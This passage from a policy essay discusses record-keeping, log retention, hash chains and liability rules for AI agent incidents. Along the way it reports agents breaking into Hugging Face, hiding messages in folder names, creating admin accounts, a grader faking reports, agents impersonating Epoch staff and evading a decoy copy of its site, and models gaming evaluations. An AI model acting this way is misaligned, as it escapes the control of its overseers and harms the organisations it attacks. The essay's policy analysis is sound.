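The agents in the Hugging Face attack also changed how they communicated. In May they left notes in files on the package server. OpenAI found that in July they put messages in folder names instead. If a regulator had responded to the May notes by requiring companies to save file contents, the required records would not have included the July messages. One agent received data as a picture of a web page and read the text from the image, so a search of text records alone could have missed the data.

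The agents' own logs should still contain the commands that created the folders and requested the picture. This is a good reason to record everything that enters and leaves each component, as Ezell and colleagues recommend, instead of listing suspicious acts in advance. Putting the record together still takes work. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent's instructions may come from a mix of the test, the scaffolding and the model's provider, so there may be no single party that has everything the agent saw.

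### How long the logs would have lasted

The incidents of 2026 provide a rough test of retention periods. Suppose each developer had automatically deleted its transcripts after 30 days or after six months, the minimum for high-risk systems under the EU AI Act. (The Act's logging rules would not have applied to these tests.)

| Incident | Age of the record when the developer found the problem | With 30-day deletion | With six-month deletion |
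|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | 9 days | Available | Available |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | Gone | Available |
| False police tip | 72 days | Gone | Available |
| Payment from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet | 67 to 96 days | Gone | Available |
| New South Wales government website | 91 to 120 days | Gone | Available |
| First US visa application | Up to 161 days | Probably gone | Available |
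| Anthropic's January break-in | 182 to 242 days | Gone | Gone |

Forlini reports that the OpenAI model in the wallet case made the payment on 26 June and that the company discovered it in September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that agents in the New South Wales case accessed unpublished bushfire data in June and that OpenAI found out on 29 September.

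Even the six-month limit would have been too short to keep the January transcripts. If the break-in happened as late as 31 January, the developer would have deleted them on 31 July, before Anthropic found them in August. A one-year period would have kept every record in the table, with about four months to spare.

Keeping transcripts for 30 days would have been enough to identify the intruder in the Hugging Face break-in, but not to explain how the behaviour developed. On 20 July, 73 days after the first warning sign, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. Transcripts going back only to 20 June would have left out the weeks when agents invented the message board and first reached the internet.

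Suspending deletion at the first alert would have helped only if the logs already went back far enough. If OpenAI had frozen a 30-day log after the alert on 27 June, its records would have started on 28 May, two days after agents were known to have reached the internet. A 60-day log would have started on 28 April and included the whole episode.

These delays probably understate how long investigators need records to be kept, because a developer can't discover an incident in a transcript it has deleted. OpenAI was also still searching. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *旗下智能体频繁闯祸，OpenAI每天要烧掉超50万美元来调查* (2026), the company was working backwards through its records one month at a time, so it would find older incidents later.

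But faster detection could make a shorter period sufficient, at least for misconduct that monitors recognize. Forlini reports that OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all its reinforcement learning and evaluation runs.

Different logs can be kept for different periods. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default period that companies extend when an incident needs investigation, and longer storage where agents make purchases or influence financial decisions. Logs of internal tests are also good candidates for long retention. Internal tests caused all the incidents in the table, and their logs usually contain far less customer data than logs of ordinary conversations, so the privacy objections to keeping them are weaker.

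### Which companies and models to cover

Thresholds based on computing power don't measure what a developer has trained a model to do. OpenAI describes the main model in the Hugging Face attack as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. A computing threshold would treat the two models similarly, even though OpenAI had trained the main model to be unusually persistent and to cooperate with other agents.

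A revenue threshold selects companies that can afford the work. In the rent case, it would probably cover the model developer but not the budgeting app company, even though the app company had the email, the system prompt and the record of the tenant's approval. The EU's list of high-risk uses can cover a small company that sells a hiring tool, but it doesn't cover an agent that pays household bills.

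Records of AI harm are likely to be scattered among many organizations. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compare this with pesticides, where farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and several government agencies each learn of different injuries. They suggest separate reporting channels for different groups. A law on logs could assign each company the records it is best placed to keep, as securities law does when an order passes between brokers.

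None of these measures settles what to do about models that a company uses only internally. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, found it worrying that the most alarming behaviour so far had come from a model that the public and the government could not see. METR's incident list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, depends mostly on what companies publish, and METR can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to report or notice.

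The rule could instead cover any agent that can spend money, use someone's account or send data outside the company. This would include the rent agent, whatever the size of its developer. But it could have missed the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had meant to keep those agents off the internet. So the rule would also have to cover tests of dangerous abilities, including tests in environments the company believes are secure.

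### What a hash chain can prove

Whatever a company records, investigators need to know whether anyone has changed it since. Suppose an agent logs three payments, of $60, $1,840 and $25. A toy hash can give each entry a fingerprint in three steps:

1. Multiply the previous entry's fingerprint by 7, using zero for the first entry.
2. Add the new payment.
3. Divide by 97 and keep the remainder.

For the second payment, 7 × 60 + 1,840 is 2,260, which leaves a remainder of 29. For the third, 7 × 29 + 25 is 228, which leaves 34. Now suppose someone changes the second payment to $184.

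| Entry | Original payment | Original fingerprint | Payment after the change | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60 | 60 | $60 | 60 |
| 2 | $1,840 | 29 | $184 | 22 |
| 3 | $25 | 34 | $25 | 82 |

The third payment is the same, but its fingerprint is different because it depends on the second. Anyone who recalculates the chain will find that it no longer ends in 34.

A forger could easily defeat this toy version, since a payment of $1,937 would also produce 29. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit fingerprint. Nobody has a practical way to find another entry with the same fingerprint.

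But a forger who controls the whole log can change the payment without finding a match, by replacing the later fingerprints with 22 and 82 so that the false log looks consistent. An agent with an administrator account, like those that OpenAI's agents created in July, might be able to do this. The company must therefore regularly send the latest fingerprint to someone outside the system, such as an auditor. If the auditor holds 34, the altered chain won't match it. Even if the company sends a fingerprint every hour, a forger can still rewrite or remove entries made since the last one was sent.

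The chain also can't prove that an entry was true when the agent wrote it. If the agent logged $184 and the bank paid $1,840, every fingerprint would still be correct. The fraudulent reports that OpenAI's grader tried to upload in October could also have had correct fingerprints. Investigators would need the bank's record to find a false payment entry, as they would for a missing one.

### Stored models and the cost of searching

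Even an accurate and complete log records only what happened in one set of circumstances. To learn whether the forged email caused the wrong payment, investigators would have to rerun the stored March version without the email. They would need several runs because a model can respond differently to the same input.

A log needs to record the exact version of a model. OpenAI reports that one of the models that attacked the company's own network on 19 July came from the same family as its next model, Astra, but had different post-training, the later stage of training in which much of a model's behaviour develops. A log that named only the family would not show which model to test.

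Saving several versions of a model may be more useful than saving one. Many of the agents in the July attack had been through training while the first message board existed. Investigators could compare a version saved before 8 May with one saved in July to see whether the model had learned to look for such boards. They would need a complete inventory of versions to do this. On 29 July, OpenAI's staff stopped a version from the main model's family that they had missed in the shutdown six days earlier.

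Storage is a small part of the expense of keeping a model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Securing it for years costs more, since a thief could use a copy without any safeguards. Old versions may also need old software and hardware to run.

Activity logs are much larger, and searching them can cost more than storing them. Kitson (2026), in *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars*, reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to analyse 50 petabytes of data, equal in size to 25,000 copies of the two-terabyte model. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte a month, storing the data would cost about $33,000 a day, so the analysis cost at least 15 times as much. OpenAI calculated that a person reading nonstop would need about 66 million years to read the data if it were all plain English text.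 It used AI for most of the screening, so the screening model's mistakes could hide an incident.

A year at that rate would cost over $180 million, more than a third of the revenue threshold for most of the state laws' duties. A smaller developer would have fewer logs to search, and OpenAI was catching up on many months at once. Still, lawmakers should count the cost of searching separately from the cost of storage. They could require companies to store everything for a set period, check a sample regularly, and run a full search only after a serious warning.

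### Three ways to write the rule

In 2003, the regulation scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lazer distinguished three kinds of rules. The first specifies what a company must do, which for AI records would mean a fixed list of fields. The second specifies the result, which would mean being able to reconstruct events. The third requires the company to plan and manage its own precautions, which would mean working out what to log.

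An inspector can quickly check records against a fixed list, and small companies know exactly what to build. The list fails when an accident depends on something it omits, such as the folder names in July. Companies may also record only what is listed, even if their engineers know that another field matters.

A duty to reconstruct events avoids that problem. The law might require a company to be able to show, within three days, what an agent received, what it did and which version was running. The company could add whatever fields its system needed. But if the regulator doesn't check this ability until after an accident, any evidence the company did not keep is already lost.

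The regulator could hold drills instead, choosing past runs at random and asking the company to reconstruct them. If 5% of runs have gaps, a drill with 20 runs has a 36% chance of missing the problem (0.95²⁰), while one with 60 runs has less than a 5% chance. But most runs in a random sample will be uneventful, and a run is harder to reconstruct if the agent broke into the logging server, so some drills should involve a staged attack.

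Under the third approach, a company would list the ways its system could fail, decide which records would reveal each one, and revise the list after near misses. Coglianese and Lazer thought such rules most useful where companies differ greatly and regulators can't easily measure the result, which describes AI safety well. But a company can do the paperwork without thinking hard, or choose the records that are cheapest to keep. The state laws already have a version of this problem, because developers write their own safety frameworks.

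A process rule also depends on developers' candour. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine industries and found that systems rarely both encourage learning and punish failures, since people who expect a fine have reason to say less. A regulator might get a more honest list of possible failures if a separate body reviewed it, as NASA handles pilots' reports for the FAA.

The three approaches work better together. A short fixed list could cover the facts that almost any inquiry needs: the time, the model version, the inputs, the actions, the approvals and an identifier that links one company's log to the next company's. Drills would test whether those records were enough to reconstruct a run, and the company would use its own analysis to add fields for its particular risks.

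Someone also needs the authority to change the list of required records. Article 11 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission amend the required contents of the technical file as technology develops. California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. An agency can usually move faster than a legislature, but companies need notice and a chance to object to fields that would be expensive to record and provide little information.

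Updates to record-keeping rules should also apply to systems already in use, unlike the FAA's 1972 rule on flight recorders, which exempted the 737. AI developers can usually add a log field with a software update, so they should often be able to comply within months. Earlier runs will still lack the new field, so investigators studying them will have to rely on whatever fuller logs the company has not yet deleted.

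## The arguments for and against requiring it now

Lawmakers could write these rules today, but people disagree about whether they should. Some want to require records and pre-release safety evidence as soon as possible. Others would rely on lawsuits and existing law, or wait for companies' voluntary practices to mature and then write them into law.

### The evidence dilemma

All three positions respond to what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, calls the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks emerges slowly. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The review recommends no particular policy.

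David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a similar problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it easily but can't foresee its harms. By the time the harms are obvious, industries have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge therefore favoured decisions that would be easy to correct later.

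A duty to keep records does fairly well by that standard. If a legislature sets the retention period too long, it can shorten the period and let companies delete the surplus, but nobody can recover records that companies deleted because the period was too short. However, storing conversations also creates a risk of leaks, which nobody can reverse.

### The case for acting now

*Trust but Verify*, by Singer and colleagues, presents California's SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma, because it requires companies to disclose evidence that lawmakers can use later. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) takes the argument further by distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, while a requirement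 to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Poor knowledge of the risks can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing knowledge.

They list 15 such rules, including external risk assessments, monitoring after release, incident reports and registration of frontier systems that a company uses only internally. One of their examples of lost knowledge is Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that sometimes threatened its users in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the technical and organizational choices behind them.

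Casper and colleagues also answer two objections, that the requirements would burden developers and that process rules will lead to stricter ones. They consider the burden modest because leading developers have already publicly committed to the most demanding measures, such as risk assessments. They argue that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

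Under their distinction, a duty to keep logs or file test results is process regulation, while a licensing rule that forbids a release until a regulator is satisfied is substantive. The ban on unreasonably risky releases in New York's original bill was also substantive. The argument is therefore much stronger for records and filed test results than for licensing.

In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but warns that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made as the work happens. If engineers record a test result in March, an auditor can check it in December, but if they write it up only when the auditor asks, the auditor has to trust their memory.

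In *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow down*, Carson (2026) wants Congress to make developers report incidents during internal training and testing and preserve the underlying logs. Carson leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation. He notes that the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to give independent evaluators continuing access, much like employees have, but argues that oversight shouldn't depend on voluntary promises.

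The most specific programme comes from GovAI, a research organization. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026, recommends that lawmakers:

- extend compulsory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use;
- specify which data developers must preserve;
- require more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions to it;
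- require independent investigations of the most serious events, and check that developers fix the failures and share the lessons;
- test legal protections for companies that report early and candidly.

According to GovAI, California officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn.

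### The case for liability and existing law

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that lawmakers should depart from existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". On this view, courts already deal with hacking, fraud and defective products, so supporters of new rules should first explain what risks AI adds. Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued in the same year that "highly committal" policy needs a high standard of evidence. Their position only partly supports Casado's, because they also called for incident reporting and monitoring.

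Some evidence from 2026 supports relying on existing rules. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, attributes the recent escapes to faulty test environments and says that years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented them. This explanation fits the Anthropic tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. It fits the false police tip less well, because that model was allowed to browse the web and did not break into anything. Even Thallam considers an incident-reporting law a plausible response.

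Critics also argue that early laws rely on expertise that doesn't exist yet. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) objects that no profession exists to do the audit the state requires. Illinois has until 2028, and guaranteed demand for audits may help create the profession. But the first auditors will have to improvise their standards, and developers may then treat those standards as settled.

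King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, thinks the FRONTIER Act avoids this danger. The bill would license independent organizations to judge whether the largest developers' safety frameworks are adequate, instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. These organizations could update their methods without waiting for Congress, but how well this worked would depend heavily on how strictly the government chose them.

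### The case for letting practice mature

In *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, Neely (2026) argues from history that "markets build the safety record first, and regulation codifies what works". In the nineteenth century, insurers paid Lloyd's Register to inspect ships decades before governments regulated them. Fire insurers funded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical devices, and US workplace law later adopted much of that system.

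Neely's modern example is an October 2026 incident in which Trajectory Labs, an evaluation company, gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, where they tried to attack the database and impersonated Epoch's staff. When Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, they realized it was a copy and twice returned to the real one. Both organizations published detailed accounts, although no regulator required them to. Epoch then proposed three minimum standards for evaluators: consent before testing, active monitoring during it and full reporting afterwards.

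The Frontier Model Forum (2026), a body set up by leading AI developers, leaves some room for compulsory reports in its proposal. It wants reporting duties to be clearly defined and based on evidence about harm, and says voluntary channels are generally better for near misses and other minor warnings. FAS, a science policy organization, has proposed a confidential national hub for voluntary reports, probably run by NIST. The federal practices of October 2026 could serve as a draft for a later law.

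According to Neely, Trajectory and Epoch were open because each was certain that the other would publish. That pressure exists only if the affected party knows what happened. Services Australia, the Philadelphia police and the US visa authorities did not realize that an AI model was involved until the developer told them. Fischer and Presta observe in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that companies decide how, when and what to report in such cases.

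The insurers in Neely's history also had to pay when a ship sank or a building burned, so they needed good information about ships and buildings. AI insurers could play a similar role, but they would first need data. Wei and Heim list estimating risks for insurance policies as one use of incident reports, which suggests that compulsory reporting could help the market that Neely expects to come first.

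Codifying existing practice also leaves out anything companies haven't chosen to do. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. The state laws then required such frameworks from the largest developers, but not the test records behind them.

### Liability when the cause is hard to prove

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) lists four considerations for choosing between liability lawsuits and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the company can pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each approach costs to run. AI developers usually know their systems better than an agency does, which is a reason to rely on liability. But if victims can't trace the harm, the developer may never face a lawsuit, and the case for regulation is stronger.

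*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) expresses this as a formula. A company spends x on precautions, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. If an accident causes harm H, the expected cost to society is x + p(x)H.

If victims can prove the cause with probability q, the company expects to pay only qH for each accident, so it chooses the x that minimizes x + p(x)qH. When q is below 1, the company has too little reason to take care. Shavell instead defines q as the chance that someone sues, which he says may be low because harm can be "difficult to trace to its source".

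In a hypothetical example, an AI agent's failure would cause $50 million of harm, and its developer can choose among three levels of testing. The developer's cheapest choice for each value of q is in bold.

| Extra testing | Cost of testing | Chance of accident | Expected cost to society | Developer's cost, q = 1 | Developer's cost, q = 0.5 | Developer's cost, q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
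| None | $0 | 10% | $5.0m | $5.0m | $2.5m | **$1.0m** |
| Basic | $1m | 4% | $3.0m | $3.0m | **$2.0m** | $1.4m |
| Thorough | $2m | 1% | $2.5m | **$2.5m** | $2.25m | $2.1m |

If victims can always prove what caused their harm, the developer chooses thorough testing, which is also best for society. If they can prove it only one time in five, the developer does no extra testing, and the expected cost to society rises from $2.5 million to $5 million.

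Shavell treats q as fixed, but an AI developer can influence it through the records it keeps. Suppose good logs cost $200,000 and raise q from 0.2 to 0.8. With the logs, the developer would choose thorough testing and expect to pay $2.6 million: $2 million for the tests, $400,000 in damages and $200,000 for the logs. Without the logs, it would skip thorough testing and expect to pay $1 million in damages, so it saves $1.6 million by not keeping them. Yet the logs would cut the expected cost to society from $5 million to $2.7 million.

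Even people who prefer liability to regulation have a strong reason to support compulsory records. The regulator can require the logs without knowing how much testing is enough, and the threat of a lawsuit then gives the developer a reason to test.

The example omits some reasons developers have to keep logs. Logs help engineers fix faults, and they can clear a company of blame, as when a patient typed the wrong dose herself. These reasons may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic still had old transcripts to search. But engineers can often get what they need from a log within weeks, so a developer may delete it before a victim complains, which can take months.

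Companies also face pressure to avoid creating damaging records. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that if an engineer describes a design's dangers in an email, an opposing lawyer may later use it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, describes evidence from cyber insurance that companies bury the findings of investigations to avoid creating proof of negligence.

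Courts could try to correct for a low q by multiplying damages. With q at 0.2, they would award five times the harm, or $250 million. But in Shavell's full model, a company can't pay more than its assets are worth. A developer worth $100 million would therefore expect to pay $20 million per accident and would choose only basic testing. Larger awards would also make it more profitable to have no log.

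The same numbers support the critics' complaint about small firms. Suppose another developer's agent could cause at most $5 million of harm. Its expected cost to society is $500,000 with no extra testing and $2.05 million with thorough testing. Requiring thorough testing of everyone would waste $1.55 million on this developer. In Shavell's model, the regulator can't see each company's risk, so a uniform standard is too strict for safe companies and too lax for dangerous ones.

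Shavell finds that combining regulation with liability is generally best, unless lawsuits give companies very little incentive to take care, in which case regulation alone does as well. The compulsory standard can often be lower when companies can also be sued, because the threat of lawsuits leads riskier companies to exceed it. For AI, this favours requiring a modest set of tests and records while also holding developers liable for any harm.

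*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) considers an alternative to ordinary lawsuits in which companies would gain immunity if they accepted measures such as outside audits and transparency. Full immunity would reduce q to zero, so the audits would have to supply all the incentive that lawsuits had provided. The Illinois audits could hardly do that, because the auditors don't have to judge whether a model is safe.

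The other alternative is a no-fault scheme, which compensates victims without deciding who was to blame. The tenant whose rent went to a stranger might get her money back sooner, but she would still need a record showing that the agent, not she, made the payment.

### The incentive not to look

A duty to record and report dangers can discourage companies from looking for them, because a company that finds fewer may face fewer claims and penalties. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a developer's old transcripts contain a serious incident. A search would cost $1 million and would certainly find any such incident. The developer would then have to report it, and would expect to pay $10 million in claims and penalties. If there is an incident and the developer doesn't search, there is a 20% chance that outsiders will discover it, with the same consequences.

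Searching costs the developer $4 million on average ($1 million plus 30% of $10 million), compared with $600,000 if it doesn't search. The example leaves out the benefit of fixing a fault before it recurs, which is one reason a responsible company might search anyway.

Even with complete immunity, the developer in the example would pay $1 million to search and $600,000 if it did nothing, so it would search only if required or rewarded. The example therefore supports the minimum standards for risk assessments that Arnold and Llerena propose.

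Companies can satisfy a minimum testing duty without learning much. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability may go undetected before release. A duty to search transcripts of past runs partly avoids this problem, because the transcripts record what agents have already done. Arnold and Llerena also cite METR's argument that periodic reports would give companies less reason to rush their assessments just before a launch.

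Confidentiality could make companies more willing to report what they find. Pustozerova and colleagues point to an EU regulation on aviation incidents that makes reporting compulsory, removes identities from the reports and protects the people who report from punishment, which is good evidence that a report can be both compulsory and protected. But keeping a report from the public must not prevent a warning to the victim, as Services Australia needed to know that its portal had a flaw.

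Who receives the reports also matters. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicize them unless operators, regulators and investigators are separate.

Even supporters of compulsory records disagree about whether to limit how the records can be used in court. GovAI would test safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports promptly. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests liability protection or credit from regulators for companies that disclose near misses. Casper and colleagues want courts to be able to compare a defendant's safety documents with those of its competitors, because they think the prospect of outside scrutiny makes developers careful.

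A law can combine the two approaches by protecting some records and not others. After an injury, it could keep the company's own analysis of its mistakes out of court, much as US law excludes the NTSB's conclusions from damages suits, but leave the logs available to the victim. Engineers could then write candidly, and q would remain high. If the law also protected the logs, victims would be no better able to prove the cause than if the company had deleted them.

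Protecting reports of near misses does less harm, since nobody has been hurt. But if a company reports a near miss in June, does nothing, and the same fault injures someone in July, the victim will want to prove that the company knew. A safe harbour that excluded the June report from evidence would reward the company for describing a fault and leaving it in place, so the protection should apply only if the company repairs the fault promptly.

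### Where the positions part

Supporters of early rules think lawmakers can correct a bad record-keeping rule, while critics expect it to become entrenched. Securities law gives some support to both views. The SEC took until 2022 to offer an alternative to its 1997 rule on unerasable storage, but brokers' basic duty to keep records has lasted since 1948. The Consolidated Audit Trail is a warning against building one large central system on an early cost estimate, though neither case suggests that AI developers should be free to delete their test results.

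Supporters and opponents also disagree about whether companies will keep and share evidence without a legal duty. Several did in 2026, and their disclosures are the best argument for voluntary practice. But Matias and Zhang (2026) note in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after the Hugging Face attack became known, developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed before. The developers already had the evidence, and a public scandal prompted them to look. Some airlines likewise upgraded their 737 flight recorders early, while others waited.

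GovAI and the Frontier Model Forum's clearest practical disagreement is over near misses. GovAI would make reporting them compulsory, while the Forum would generally leave it voluntary. Sidhu and colleagues still list the proper scope of compulsory reporting as an open problem. Medical device law requires reports of dangerous malfunctions, whereas the aviation industry learns much from voluntary reports. The message board that OpenAI's staff found on 27 June is a strong argument for some duty to report, because an outsider who read about it might have questioned the decision to continue the test. But if developers had to report every odd action, such a warning would be hard to find among thousands of trivial ones.

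The case for requiring safety evidence before release is weaker than the case for requiring records. Tests before sale might well have missed the slow failures of the metal hips, and the main model in the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release. Better tests might have prevented the release of the GPT-4o update that flattered users, but only if OpenAI had known what to test for. A rule requiring companies to file their test records would be easier to defend on present evidence than one treating passing the tests as proof of safety.

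There is also disagreement about whom a duty should cover. Revenue thresholds would resolve much of the complaint about small firms, but Matias and Zhang warn that frontier developers are only part of the problem. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers demonstrated that publicly available AI models, running on local machines, could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer of such a model has no log of what it does on a stranger's computer, and a criminal who runs it won't keep one for investigators. Tracing that kind of attack would therefore depend on records kept by victims and network operators, and lawsuits could not reach the attacker unless someone identified them.
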